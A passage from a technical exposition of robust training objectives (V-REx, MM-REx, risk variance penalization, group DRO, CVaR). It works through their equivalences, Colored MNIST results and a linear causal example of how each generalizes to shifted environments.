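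A negative weight can describe a real environment. Suppose the two countries with cow pictures differ only in the share of cows on grass, which is 80% in one and 90% in the other. With weights of $1-q$ and $q$, the mixture's share is $0.8+0.1q$. Convex mixtures cover only shares from 80% to 90%, but $q=-7$ gives a share of 10%, as in a country where nearly all cows live on sand. The grass classifier's extrapolated risk is then 8 × 0.20 − 7 × 0.10 = 0.90, which matches its error rate in such a country. A classifier with equal risks in the two training countries has the same risk at every $q$. Krueger and colleagues describe equalizing the risks as flattening a plane, so that a larger shift of the same kind no longer changes the risk.

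The same limit on the weights also allows $q=8$, which would put 160% of the cows on grass. Krueger and colleagues call such mixtures quasiprobability distributions because they can give some examples a negative probability. These mixtures can affect training. For example, a classifier that answers "cow" only when there is no grass is wrong on 80% and 90% of the pictures, so its worst extrapolated error rate is 8 × 0.90 − 7 × 0.80 = 160%. Negative weights can also make the objective non-convex even when every risk is convex, so the convergence guarantee for group DRO does not automatically apply.

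Extrapolation covers only the kinds of change that appear in the training data. Bellot and van der Schaar (2022), in *Accounting for Unobserved Confounding in Domain Generalization*, illustrate this with a variable whose mean is 0 in one environment and 1 in another. If the weights can go down to −1, the mixtures have means from −1 to 2. If both environments have the same mean, so does every mixture, and extrapolation cannot prepare the model for a change in it. The minimum allowed weight therefore controls how large a shift the model prepares for, and the choice of training environments determines the shift's direction.

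### Mean plus standard deviation as a worst case

MM-REx limits each weight separately. Limiting how far the weights as a whole may move from equality gives a direct link to the variance. Measure that movement by the *chi-square distance*

$$D(q)=\frac1m\sum_{e=1}^m(mq_e-1)^2.$$

It is 0 for equal weights and $m-1$ when one environment has all the weight. Xie, Ye and colleagues (2020), in *Risk Variance Penalization*, considered all the weights within a certain distance, a "ball" around equal weights, and proved that

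$$\max_q\Big\{\sum_{e=1}^m q_eR_e\;:\;\sum_{e=1}^m q_e=1,\ D(q)\le\lambda^2\Big\}=\bar R+\lambda s.$$

The right-hand side is their objective, *risk variance penalization* (RVP), though the penalty is on the standard deviation. The proof takes three steps:

1. Write each weight as $q_e=(1+u_e)/m$. The $u_e$ add up to zero, and their mean square, which equals $D(q)$, is at most $\lambda^2$.
2. The weighted risk is then $\bar R+\frac1m\sum_e u_e(R_e-\bar R)$. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the second term is at most the root mean square of the $u_e$ times that of the deviations, so at most $\lambda s$.
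3. The limit is reached when the $u_e$ are proportional to the deviations, which gives the weights

$$q_e=\frac1m\Big(1+\lambda\,\frac{R_e-\bar R}{s}\Big).$$

These worst-case weights have the same form as the V-REx weights, with $\lambda/s$ in place of $2\beta$. This holds for any risks, as long as the weights are allowed to be negative.

For ordinary mixtures, all the weights must be at least zero. The environment with the lowest risk, $R_{\min}$, has the smallest weight, so the condition is

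$$\lambda\le\frac{s}{\bar R-R_{\min}}.$$

For the four risks, $s=0.0935$ and the limit is $0.0935/0.10 = 0.935$. Up to this limit, penalizing the standard deviation is exactly equivalent to taking the worst case over ordinary mixtures. If the weights have a general lower limit $\lambda_{\min}$, the limit on the penalty is multiplied by $1-m\lambda_{\min}$.

Xie and colleagues state the condition in terms of $\rho=m\lambda^2$, but the printed version has an extra 2 in the denominator, so it is safe but stricter than necessary. For the four risks, the printed condition would set the limit at 0.661 instead of 0.935. Their proof gives the condition without the 2. The extra 2 may have come from an earlier paper that defines the chi-square distance with a factor of ½.

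Beyond the limit, the answer depends on whether negative weights are allowed:

| λ | Weights if any sign is allowed | R̄ + λs | Weights if none may be negative | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.12, 0.18, 0.25, 0.45 | 0.247 | the same | 0.247 |
| 0.935 | 0, 0.125, 0.25, 0.625 | 0.288 | the same | 0.288 |
| 1.31 | −0.10, 0.07, 0.25, 0.78 | 0.323 | 0, 0, 0.20, 0.80 | 0.320 |
| 1.87 | −0.25, 0, 0.25, 1 | 0.375 | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 0.350 |

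When weights must be non-negative, the worst-case weights are zero for environments whose risk is below some threshold, and proportional to the excess over that threshold for the rest. Levy and colleagues give a formula for a closely related objective in which losses below the threshold also contribute nothing. Once $\lambda$ reaches $\sqrt{m-1}$ (1.73 for four environments), the ball contains every ordinary mixture, so the non-negative worst case is the same as group DRO's. If negative weights are allowed, the worst case keeps growing with $\lambda$ and soon exceeds every training risk.

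A small enough $\lambda$ also rules out negative weights, whatever the risks are. *Re-weighting Based Group Fairness Regularization via Classwise Robust Optimization* (Jung, Park and colleagues, 2023) shows that no weight in the formula can be below $\big(1-\lambda\sqrt{m-1}\big)/m$, so all the weights are non-negative whenever $\lambda\le1/\sqrt{m-1}$, which is 0.577 for four environments and 0.333 for ten. The paper's own method allows negative weights because it aims for equal accuracy across groups within each class. It calculates the weights and trains on the reweighted losses. Directly minimizing a smooth approximation of the accuracy gap performed poorly in the paper's experiments.

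Xie and colleagues describe RVP as equivalent to MM-REx, but with more than two environments this is true only in the sense that, for any one model, some $\lambda$ makes the two objectives equal. The right $\lambda$ differs between models. For example, a model with risks of 0.15, 0.15, 0.15 and 0.35 and a model with risks of 0.05, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.25 both have a mean of 0.20 and a standard deviation of 0.087, so they tie under RVP and V-REx at every penalty strength. MM-REx with $\lambda_{\min}=-1/4$ gives 0.50 for the first model and 0.30 for the second. The second model also has the lower group DRO objective, 0.25 compared with 0.35. The results differ because variance treats deviations above and below the mean alike, while MM-REx and group DRO give the most weight to the highest risk.

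Xie and colleagues suggest setting $\lambda$ to $1.96/\sqrt m$, or 1.13 for three environments. They treat the training environments as random draws from a larger population, and choose $\lambda$ so that $\bar R+\lambda s$ is probably above the population's average risk. The argument relies on a normal approximation for large numbers of environments, which is crude for three. It also concerns the average new environment, so it gives no guarantee for a particularly bad one. (Other methods aim at a quantile of the risks.)

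### A bound on CVaR

CVaR fits into the same picture because its weights also lie inside a chi-square ball. They add up to one and none exceeds $1/(\alpha m)$, so

$$D(q)=m\sum_{e=1}^m q_e^2-1\;\le\; m\cdot\frac1{\alpha m}\sum_{e=1}^m q_e-1=\frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}.$$

The identity then gives

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha\le\bar R+s\sqrt{\frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}}.$$

For the worst half of the four environments, the bound is 0.20 + 0.0935 = 0.294, and the true CVaR is 0.275. For the worst quarter, where CVaR equals the largest risk, the bound is 0.362 and the true value is 0.350. The bound is exact at $\alpha=1/2$ for risks such as 0.10, 0.10, 0.30 and 0.30, where the two risks in each half are equal.

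A low mean and a low standard deviation therefore guarantee a good worst fraction, even if some weights in the identity are negative. But a high standard deviation doesn't imply a bad worst fraction, since a single unusually easy environment can make the standard deviation high.

### The same identity for single examples

The link between variance and worst cases was already known for individual training examples. *Variance-based regularization with convex objectives* (Duchi and Namkoong, 2016) used it to deal with sampling error. The average loss on $n$ training examples may differ from the true risk by chance, and the difference is likely to be larger when the losses vary more. It therefore makes sense to minimize the average loss plus a multiple of its standard deviation.

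That sum is hard to minimize because the standard deviation may be non-convex even when every loss is convex. In Duchi and Namkoong's example, the loss is $|\theta-X|$ and $X$ is equally likely to be −2, −1, 0, 1 or 2. The standard deviation of the loss has several local minima as $\theta$ changes. It is the same at $\theta=2$ as at $\theta=1{,}000$, since increasing $\theta$ beyond 2 raises every loss by the same amount. The worst case over ordinary, non-negative reweightings is convex if the losses are, so they minimize that instead.

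They define the chi-square distance with the factor of ½ and use a ball of radius $\rho/n$, which corresponds to $\lambda=\sqrt{2\rho/n}$. If the losses span a range of at most $M$, the worst case is at most $2M\rho/n$ below the mean plus $\lambda s$. With enough examples, the two are exactly equal with high probability. *Distributionally Robust Submodular Maximization* (2018) applies the idea to choosing sets of items. It also finds exact equality when the sample variance is high enough, and gives an exact algorithm for the worst case that works even when the variance is lower.

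Negative weights are rarely a concern in this setting because the ball is so small. With $\rho=3$ and 10,000 examples, $\lambda$ is about 0.024, and the formula gives a negative weight only if a loss is more than about 41 standard deviations below the mean. With four environments and a $\lambda$ near 1, a loss only about one standard deviation below the mean can get a negative weight.

The radius of the ball also changes what the method is good for. Kumar, Majmundar and colleagues (2023) summarize earlier results on this in *Stochastic Re-weighted Gradient Descent via Distributionally Robust Optimization*. A radius that shrinks in proportion to $1/n$ gives the mean plus a standard deviation and helps with sampling error, while a fixed radius gives good performance on the tail of the losses. Penalties on a handful of environments usually need a large radius to have much effect. Duchi and Namkoong's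 large-sample guarantees are therefore of little use for these penalties, though the algebra is the same.

### With two environments, the objectives form one family

With two environments, $s$ is half the difference between the risks. If $R_1$ is the larger one,

$$\bar R+\lambda s=\frac{1+\lambda}{2}R_1+\frac{1-\lambda}{2}R_2.$$

At $\lambda=0$ this is ERM's objective, and at $\lambda=1$ it is $R_1$, which is group DRO's objective. Values in between interpolate between the two, so $\lambda=1/2$ puts three quarters of the weight on the worse environment. Above 1, the objective extrapolates, and the better environment's weight is negative. At $\lambda=3$, for example, the worse environment has weight 2 and the better one has weight −1.

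RVP and MM-REx are also the same objective here, with $\lambda=1-2\lambda_{\min}$. Krueger and colleagues show that MM-REx is equivalent to penalizing the absolute difference between the two risks. CVaR covers the range from ERM to group DRO, with $\lambda=(1-\alpha)/\alpha$ for $\alpha$ between 1/2 and 1, but it cannot go beyond $\lambda=1$ for any $\alpha$.

For the grass classifier, with risks of 0.20 and 0.10, the objective is $0.15+0.05\lambda$. The shape classifier has a risk of 0.25 in both countries, so its objective is 0.25 for every $\lambda$. The shape classifier has the lower objective only when $\lambda$ exceeds 2, which is well past the point where the easier country's weight becomes negative.

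### Why V-REx pushes less as the risks converge

V-REx penalizes $s^2$ instead of $s$. It too can be written as a worst case, with a cost for moving the weights in place of a fixed limit:

$$\bar R+\beta s^2=\max_q\Big\{\sum_{e=1}^m q_eR_e-\frac{1}{4\beta}D(q)\;:\;\sum_{e=1}^m q_e=1\Big\}.$$

The weights that reach this maximum are the V-REx gradient weights. *Learning the Robustness Mechanism with Bilevel Optimization* (2026) uses a version of group DRO with the same kind of quadratic penalty but allows only non-negative weights. Allowing negative weights as well turns the worst case in its objective into V-REx.

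This form also bounds the largest training risk. Putting all the weight on the worst environment gives $D(q)=m-1$, and the value there can't exceed the maximum over all weights, so the largest risk is at most $\bar R+\beta s^2+(m-1)/(4\beta)$. For the four risks and $\beta=10$, the bound is 0.2875 + 0.075 = 0.3625, compared with a true maximum of 0.35. The last term doesn't depend on the model, so V-REx minimizes an upper bound on group DRO's objective, though the bound and the objective can have different minimizers.

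Comparing the weights of V-REx and RVP shows that they take the same gradient step when

$$\lambda=2\beta s.$$

A fixed $\beta$ therefore acts like a $\lambda$ that shrinks as the risks converge. For the four risks, $\beta=10$ corresponds to $\lambda=1.87$. If training brings them all ten times closer to their mean, to 0.19, 0.195, 0.20 and 0.215, the relative V-REx weights change from −1, 0, 1 and 4 to 0.8, 0.9, 1 and 1.3, which is close to ERM's equal weights. With $\lambda$ fixed at 1.87, RVP's relative weights remain −1, 0, 1 and 4 however small the differences become.

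As a result, RVP can make the risks exactly equal at a finite penalty strength, while V-REx often stops short. Consider a classifier that uses shape for a randomly chosen fraction $p$ of the cow pictures and grass for the rest. Its mean risk is $0.15+0.10p$ and its standard deviation is $s=0.05(1-p)$, so lowering $s$ raises the mean risk by twice as much. RVP is minimized at $p=0$ when $\lambda$ is below 2 and at $p=1$, where the risks are equal, when $\lambda$ is above 2. V-REx is minimized at $p=0$ until $\beta$ exceeds 20, and then at $p=1-20/\beta$. This gives 0.5 at $\beta=40$, 0.9 at $\beta=200$ and 0.99 at $\beta=2{,}000$, so the classifier still uses grass for some pictures at any finite $\beta$.

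*From Objectives to What Models Learn* (Wang, He and Cui, 2026) draws a similar distinction using mathematics from the physics of phase transitions. In its simplest model, a feature's influence on the prediction is the product of two trainable weights. Penalties of second order in these weights can eliminate the feature at a finite strength, while fourth-order penalties only shrink its influence gradually. If the feature is the only reason the risks differ, $s$ is roughly proportional to its influence when that influence is small. So $s$ is of second order in the weights and $s^2$ of fourth order, which fits the behaviour of RVP and V-REx in the cow example.

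The fading pull also helps by keeping the variance penalty's gradient smooth where the risks are equal. The standard deviation has a kink there, so a tiny change in the model that alters which environment is worse can make RVP's weights jump. Krueger and colleagues plotted the gradients for two environments and found that V-REx's gradients change direction smoothly as the risks approach equality, while MM-REx's do not. They think this may explain why V-REx trained more stably and did better in their experiments.

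The two penalty strengths also depend differently on the scale of the loss. Measuring a classifier's loss in bits instead of natural units multiplies every risk by 1.44. RVP's weights stay the same, because $\lambda$ multiplies a ratio of risks. V-REx's weights become more unequal unless $\beta$ is divided by 1.44, so a value of $\beta$ that works for one loss function or dataset may be much too strong or too weak for another.

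## Do the two objectives choose the same predictor?

The error rates in the cow example are also those of Colored MNIST, a dataset on which several papers have compared the two objectives. Arjovsky and colleagues built it in 2019 from pictures of handwritten digits. The task is to tell the digits 0–4 from 5–9, and a classifier can do this by the digit's shape or by its colour. The construction has three steps:

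1. Label a picture 0 if it shows a digit from 0 to 4, and 1 otherwise.
2. Flip the label at random in 25% of the pictures, so that even a perfect reader of digits is wrong a quarter of the time.
3. Colour each picture red or green to match its final label, with some exceptions. The colour matches the label in 80% of pictures in one training environment, 90% in the other and only 10% in the test environment.

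A classifier that uses only colour therefore has the same training error rates as the grass classifier, 20% and 10%, but errs on 90% of the test pictures. One that uses only shape errs on 25% of pictures in every environment. As with the cows, ERM, group DRO and CVaR select colour, while V-REx selects shape only when $\beta$ is above 40, RVP when $\lambda$ is above 2 and MM-REx when $\lambda_{\min}$ is below −0.5.

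### Networks that use both colour and shape

A real network can combine features instead of choosing one, and it normally trains on cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability it assigns to the correct label. The two objectives therefore select from a continuous range of predictors.

Suppose colour matches the label in a share $r$ of pictures. The best possible network starts from even odds. It multiplies the odds of the label that matches the colour by $r/(1-r)$, and the odds of the label that matches the shape by 3, because shape is right three times as often as it is wrong. Its answer follows colour if $r$ is above 75% and shape if below.

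If the 80% environment has weight $q$ and the 90% environment has weight $1-q$, colour matches the label in a share $r=0.9-0.1q$ of pictures in the mixture. Each objective selects the best network for some such mixture, but the objectives differ in how far that mixture lies from the training environments. For V-REx, the worst-case form from the previous section shows that the penalty strength $\beta$ corresponding to a given $q$ is $2q-1$ divided by the difference between the two training risks.

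| λ (RVP) | β (V-REx) | Weights on 80% and 90% environments | Colour matches label in mixture | Risk, 80% | Risk, 90% | Risk, test | Answer follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ERM) | 0 | 0.5, 0.5 | 85% | 0.423 | 0.286 | 1.381 | colour |
| 1 (group DRO) | 9.3 | 1, 0 | 80% | 0.415 | 0.308 | 1.169 | colour |
| 2 | 24 | 1.5, −0.5 | 75% | 0.421 | 0.337 | 1.011 | tie |
| 3 | 47 | 2, −1 | 70% | 0.436 | 0.371 | 0.887 | shape |
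| 5 | 164 | 3, −2 | 60% | 0.486 | 0.456 | 0.700 | shape |
| 7 | infinite | 4, −3 | 50% | 0.562 | 0.562 | 0.562 | shape |

At a $\beta$ of about 9.3, V-REx and group DRO select the same predictor, the network that is best for the 80% environment alone. Group DRO would select this network even without the 90% environment, so it does not use the difference in colour's reliability between the two environments. With a stronger variance penalty, V-REx does use this difference and selects a network that relies more on shape than group DRO's does.

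Accuracy improves before colour's influence is gone. At $\beta=47$ the network already classifies by shape, so its accuracy is 75% in every environment, but colour still affects its confidence. Its cross-entropy in the test environment is 0.887, which is worse than the 0.693 it would get by giving both labels a probability of one half. V-REx removes colour's influence completely only in the limit, while RVP does so at $\lambda=7$ and MM-REx at $\lambda_{\min}=-3$.

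Krueger and colleagues saw a similar pattern in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* when they trained networks with different penalty weights $\beta$. Larger values of $\beta$ made the risks more similar across environments, but the network trained with $\beta=100$ had the lowest worst-case training risk. Group DRO would therefore select that network over the ones that relied less on colour.

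### Why group DRO can't ignore colour here

The table assumes an ideal network, but a general theorem leads to the same conclusion for any differentiable model. Arjovsky and colleagues proved a version of it in 2019, as an argument against using robust optimization to find invariant predictors. Słowik and Bottou (2022), in *On Distributionally Robust Optimization and Data Rebalancing*, removed one of its technical conditions. Their version says that if $\theta^*$ is a local minimum of the group DRO objective, there are convex weights $q_e$ for which

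$$\sum_{e=1}^m q_e\nabla R_e(\theta^*)=0.$$

In other words, every group DRO solution is a stationary point of ordinary training on some convex mixture of the environments. The proof is short:

1. Take the gradients of all the risks at $\theta^*$, together with all their convex mixtures. If zero is among them, there is nothing left to prove.
2. If zero is not among them, let $u$ be the mixture closest to zero. Because the set of mixtures is convex, every environment's gradient has a positive inner product with $u$.
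3. A small step in the direction $-u$ then lowers every risk at once, and therefore the largest risk too. But this is impossible if $\theta^*$ is a local minimum.

For a network that uses only shape, giving colour a little influence changes the risk at a rate of −0.225 in the 80% environment and −0.300 in the 90% environment, per unit of the logarithm of colour's odds factor. Both rates are negative, so no convex weights can make them cancel. The shape-only network is therefore not even a local minimum for group DRO. The weights 4 and −3, in the last row of the table, do make them cancel, since 4 × (−0.225) − 3 × (−0.300) = 0.

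Subtracting a baseline from each environment's risk, to allow for differences in difficulty, doesn't change this. The baselines are constants, so they don't affect the gradients, and Słowik and Bottou's theorem covers them.

For convex losses, the theorem makes group DRO redundant in principle, since training on the right mixture would give the same result, as Sagawa and colleagues also proved. Słowik and Bottou add a converse that holds without convexity. Any local minimum of a weighted mixture is also a local minimum of group DRO when its own risks are used as the baselines, because a nearby model that improved on it would have to lower every risk, and therefore the mixture's risk. Choosing baselines is thus largely equivalent to choosing weights.

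With non-convex losses, a stationary point need not be a minimum. Słowik and Bottou give an example with one parameter $w$ and two risks, $\tanh(1+w)$ and $\tanh(1-w)$, plus a tiny term that keeps the solutions finite. The larger risk is smallest at $w=0$, where both equal 0.76. Their average is also stationary there, but at a peak. At $w=2$ the average is only 0.12, although one risk has risen to 0.995. Ordinary training on the equal mixture would therefore move away from the group DRO solution. Sagawa and colleagues' counterexample to fixed weights is compatible with the theorem for the same reason.

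Słowik and Bottou expect this to be rare in large networks, because the loss surfaces along typical training paths are nearly flat except in a few directions, where they curve upwards. But they say that a definite answer needs more evidence. In an earlier version of their work, *Algorithmic Bias and Data Bias* (2021), they point out that the usual algorithms with moving weights fail to find group DRO solutions that aren't local minima of the corresponding mixture. So in practice, group DRO probably finds a solution close to the one we would get by training on a well-chosen mixture, if we knew the mixture in advance.

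Neither approach helps with the original Colored MNIST environments. For any convex weights, colour matches the label in 80% to 90% of the mixture, so the best network for that mixture predicts the label from colour.

### Drawing the groups differently

Group DRO's choice changes if we instead group the same training pictures by whether their colour matches their label. Predicting from colour is then wrong on 0% of the matching group and 100% of the other, while predicting from shape is wrong on 25% of each. Group DRO selects shape because its maximum error is 0.25, compared with 1.00 for colour. V-REx also selects shape, at every $\beta$, because shape has zero variance and, with the groups weighted equally, a lower mean error. Only ERM on the pooled pictures still selects colour, since the matching group makes up 85% of the data.

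The same holds for networks that combine the features. In an equal mixture of the two groups, colour matches the label half the time, so it carries no information about the label and the best network ignores it. That network's cross-entropy is 0.562 in both groups.

In this example, group DRO favours shape over colour if colour does worse than shape in at least one training environment, even if no environment reverses the shortcut. If we add a third environment where colour matches the label in 70% of pictures, colour's worst error rate rises to 30%, and group DRO switches to shape. The network still uses colour to some extent, though, and ignores it entirely only if colour matches the label in half of the pictures or fewer in at least one environment.

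Garg, Aïvodji and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification*, derive a similar result for continuous features. They consider a core feature and a spurious one, each with Gaussian noise of variance 1. The core feature's mean is $+\mu_c$ for one label and $-\mu_c$ for the other. The spurious feature's mean is $\pm\mu_s$, with a sign that agrees with the label in one group and disagrees in the other. A linear classifier with weights $w_s$ and $w_c$ has a worst-group error of

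$$\Phi\!\left(-\frac{w_c\mu_c-|w_s|\mu_s}{\sqrt{w_s^2+w_c^2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. Any weight on the spurious feature, positive or negative, makes the fraction smaller and the error larger. The minimax classifier therefore sets $w_s=0$ and has an error of $\Phi(-\mu_c)$ in both groups. With $\mu_c=1$ this is 15.9%, however strong the spurious feature is. Its variance is zero and its equally weighted mean is also the lowest possible, so V-REx agrees with group DRO here too.

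Garg and colleagues use this calculation to argue for separate classifiers. With $\mu_s=2$, a classifier specialized for one group misclassifies only 1.3% of that group, and they say that a model with separate parts for the groups removes the gap. But a specialist helps only if we know which group a new example belongs to. In an equal mixture of the two groups, the spurious feature is independent of the label, so without the group label no classifier can have an average or worst-group error below 15.9%, and group DRO's solution is the best available.

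How the groups are defined explains most of the apparent conflict between papers that report good results with group DRO and papers that report bad ones. Sagawa and colleagues make a group for every combination of label and suspected shortcut. In MultiNLI the shortcut is a negation word such as "never" or "nothing", which is common in contradictions. Three labels, with and without negation, make six groups, and the smallest contains 1,521 of the 206,175 training examples. Examples that break the shortcut therefore have their own groups, however few there are. Waterbirds has the same design. In the original Colored MNIST, however, each environment mixes pictures that break the shortcut with many more that follow it.

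Grouping by agreement requires knowing what the shortcut is and having a label for it on every training example, while labels such as the name of a hospital often come with the data. On Colored MNIST, someone who knew the shortcut could instead convert the pictures to grey, but removing the background from a photograph of a bird is harder. If colour matched the label in every training picture, the group where they disagree would be empty and regrouping would not help.

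When the shortcut is unknown, researchers can infer the groups. EIIL, a method that Garg and colleagues describe, searches for the division of the data that maximizes an invariance penalty. Just Train Twice starts from a network's mistakes, and Garg and colleagues use a calculation to show why this can work. If the shortcut fails for 5% of examples and an early network follows it 98% of the time, examples that break the shortcut make up about 72% of the network's errors.

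Garg and colleagues also quote a result for group DRO on another version of Colored MNIST, with five classes of digits and a matching colour for each. Group DRO was trained with group labels and reached 78.5% accuracy in the worst group. The task is too different for a direct comparison with the results below, but the result shows that colour itself does not prevent group DRO from working.

### A check for agreement

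The group risks of the group DRO solution can be used to tell whether a strong variance penalty would lead to a different predictor. If the solution has the same risk in every group, then by Diana and colleagues' argument about minimax models, no other equal-risk predictor can have a lower risk, so V-REx selects the same predictor as $\beta$ goes to infinity. If one group's risk is clearly worse than the others', a strong enough variance penalty will select a different predictor.

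In the table for the original environments, group DRO's risks are 0.415 and 0.308, and the two objectives choose different predictors. After regrouping, both risks are 0.562 and the objectives choose the same predictor. Słowik and Bottou show an intermediate case, in which a linear classifier is trained on a majority group and a minority group. ERM classifies 97% of the majority and 58% of the minority correctly, while group DRO classifies 83% and 82% correctly. Group DRO nearly equalizes the accuracies without penalizing their difference, because the two groups need different decision boundaries and the classifier has only one.

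Krueger and colleagues give an example of the same rule without a spurious feature. A model has to guess whether an input is positive or negative, with no information to tell them apart, and environments differ only in their share of positive inputs. A missed positive has a loss of 4 and a false alarm has a loss of 1. If the model answers "negative" 20% of the time, its risk is 0.8 in every environment.

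With costly shares of 30% and 40% in training, group DRO selects the predictor that always answers "costly", which has risks of 0.7 and 0.6. A strong variance penalty selects the 20% rule, which is worse in both environments but would be better in an environment with hardly any costly inputs. With shares of 10% and 40%, both objectives select the 20% rule, because the training environments now lie on both sides of the share at which the best answer changes and group DRO also has to hedge.

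### Results on Colored MNIST

Experiments with trained networks match the analysis. Krueger and colleagues used Arjovsky and colleagues' training settings and changed only the penalty. In *Probable Domain Generalization via Quantile Risk Minimization*, Eastwood, Robey and colleagues (2022) trained a small network with two hidden layers, either from a random start or after 400 steps of ERM. They repeated each experiment with 10 random seeds. The table gives accuracies in per cent.

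| Method | Krueger and colleagues, training | Krueger and colleagues, test | Eastwood and colleagues, test, after ERM | Eastwood and colleagues, test, random start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V-REx | 71.5 | 68.7 | 71.6 | 55.2 |
| MM-REx | 72.4 | 66.1 | – | – |
| Group DRO | 88.9 | 22.3 | 29.0 | 27.3 |
| ERM | 87.4 | 17.1 | 27.9 | 27.9 |
| ERM on grey pictures | 73.5 | 73.0 | 72.1 | 72.1 |

Group DRO is only slightly better than ERM and much worse than guessing, which would give 50%. A classifier that followed colour perfectly would score 10% on the test environment, so these networks learned something about shape but mostly relied on colour. The training accuracies above 85% suggest some memorization, because colour matches the label in only 85% of the training pictures.

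V-REx's results depend on tuning with data from the test environment. Krueger and colleagues mark some of the accuracies in their comparison as tuned on the test set. Eastwood and colleagues selected every method's settings on validation images from the test environment, and chose the search ranges by looking at test performance. They call this "not ideal" but hard to avoid on this dataset. Group DRO was tuned the same way and still reached only 29.0%, so poor tuning doesn't explain its failure. V-REx's 71.6% shows what it can do when someone already knows which penalty works.

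Without that knowledge, its advantage disappears. Krueger and colleagues also ran V-REx in DomainBed, a benchmark suite, and selected settings on held-out data from the training environments. V-REx then scored 52.1% on Colored MNIST and ERM 52.0%. (DomainBed averages over every choice of test environment, so these figures aren't comparable with the ones above.) V-REx does no better here because colour predicts the label correctly 85% of the time on data from the training environments and shape 75%, so validation accuracy favours settings at which the penalty has failed to remove colour. Validating on the worst training environment doesn't solve this, since colour is still more accurate than shape there, at 80% to 75%.

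The timing of the penalty also matters, as the difference between 71.6% and 55.2% shows. Krueger and colleagues explain that a strong penalty applied before the network has learned useful features pushes it towards giving the same answer for every picture, which makes the risks equal but is useless. They got the best results by raising the penalty sharply after about 100 passes through the data.

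Even with a suitable schedule, good settings can be rare. Krueger and colleagues tested V-REx on three harder versions of the dataset, in which the training environments also differed in their mix of classes, digits or shades of colour. They tried 340 random settings for each degree of imbalance. At strong imbalances, only 4.4%, 23.7% and 2.0% of the settings, respectively, gave better-than-chance accuracy.

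Xie and colleagues tested the objectives on nine environments, in which the colour label differs from the true label in 10%, 20% and so on up to 90% of pictures. They trained on the first two or on the last two. To measure how much a network had learned from the digits' shapes, they repeated each experiment with half of all labels flipped, which makes shape useless, and compared the accuracies. Networks trained with V-REx or RVP had learned from the shapes, but those trained with ERM or group DRO had not. The researchers report the best test accuracy within 500 passes through the data, so this comparison also uses test results to decide when to stop training.

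### When equal risks are not enough

The network that gives the same answer for every picture also has equal risks, so equal risks don't identify the shape rule. The penalty works only together with the mean risk, which is lower for the shape rule (0.562) than for that network (0.693).

Xie and colleagues demonstrated this with an objective that pushes both training risks towards a common target without otherwise minimising them. They set the target to 0.5 for the first 100 passes and then to 5,000, so the network moved through a range of risk levels while its two risks stayed similar. Its best accuracy was almost the same whether or not shape carried any information, so it had ignored the digits. The network followed colour after 100 passes and the opposite of colour after 200.

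Two opposite colour rules can both have nearly equal risks across environments because cross-entropy depends on confidence as well as accuracy. A network can follow colour for most pictures and offset the resulting difference in risk with a few extremely confident predictions in the other direction. Its risks are then similar across environments even though its accuracies differ. Such a network has a high mean risk, so minimising the V-REx objective would favour a network that uses shape, provided that training gets far enough to find one.

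A very strong penalty can also reject a good predictor. *Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization* (Jalaldoust, Bellot and Bareinboim, 2025) compares three classifiers for a label that depends on ten binary causes and noise. The first uses only the causes. The second also uses a variable that reveals the noise in the training environments but is random in the new one. The third uses only a consequence of the label, which the same mechanism produces in every environment.

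| Classifier uses | Error, training 1 | Error, training 2 | Error, new environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causes and unstable variable | 1% | 4% | 49% |
| Causes only | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Stable consequence | 3% | 5% | 4% |

Group DRO selects the classifier with the unstable variable, because its maximum training error, 4%, is lower than the 5% of the classifier with the stable consequence. V-REx makes the same choice when $\beta$ is below 120. Between 120 and 1,600, it selects the classifier with the stable consequence, which makes the fewest errors of the three in the new environment. These thresholds are approximate, since they depend on small differences between rounded error rates. Above 1,600, V-REx selects the classifier that uses only the causes, because its training risks are exactly equal, but this classifier makes five times as many errors in the new environment as the one with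 the stable consequence.

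## Which choice holds up in environments never seen in training?

How well a predictor does in a new environment depends mainly on how far the spurious feature can shift. A small linear model, which Eastwood and colleagues use in their experiments, makes this easy to calculate. As in Arjovsky and colleagues' numerical example, $X_1$ causes $Y$, and $Y$ causes $X_2$:

$$Y = X_1 + N_Y,\qquad X_2 = Y + N_2.$$

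The noise $N_Y$ has variance 2 in every environment, while the variance $v$ of $N_2$ changes, so $X_2$ is the spurious feature. Consider predictors of the form $(1-b)X_1+bX_2$. Their error is $bN_2-(1-b)N_Y$, so the risk under squared error is

$$R_v(b)=2(1-b)^2+b^2v.$$

Suppose $v$ is 1 in one training environment and 2 in the other. Any $b$ other than 0 gives a higher risk in the second environment than in the first, so group DRO minimizes the risk in the second. Its solution is $b=0.5$, with risks of 0.75 and 1. The only equal-risk predictor of this form is $b=0$, which uses the cause alone and has a risk of 2 in every environment. Its training risks are much higher than group DRO's, but in a new environment group DRO's predictor has a risk of $0.5+0.25v$, which is higher than 2 when $v$ is above 6.

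Penalizing the standard deviation (RVP) gives the predictors in between. The mean training risk is $2(1-b)^2+1.5b^2$ and the standard deviation is $b^2/2$, so the objective is

$$\bar R+\lambda s=2(1-b)^2+\Big(1.5+\frac{\lambda}{2}\Big)b^2.$$

This equals the risk in an environment with $v=1.5+\lambda/2$, so choosing the penalty strength $\lambda$ means choosing how large a shift to prepare for.

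| Objective | b | Best for v = | Risk at v = 1 | v = 2 | v = 6 | v = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.57 | 1.5 | 0.69 | 1.02 | 2.33 | 6.90 |
| Group DRO (RVP, λ = 1) | 0.50 | 2 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 5.50 |
| RVP, λ = 9 | 0.25 | 6 | 1.19 | 1.25 | 1.50 | 2.38 |
| RVP, λ = 37 | 0.09 | 20 | 1.66 | 1.67 | 1.70 | 1.82 |
| Equal risks | 0 | infinite | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |

Increasing $\beta$ moves V-REx through the same predictors, but more slowly. It selects group DRO's predictor at $\beta=4$, $b=0.27$ at $\beta=100$, and $b=0.14$ at $\beta=1{,}000$. The last two predictors are the best choices when $v$ is about 5.3 and 11.9, respectively.

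### Bounded and unbounded shifts

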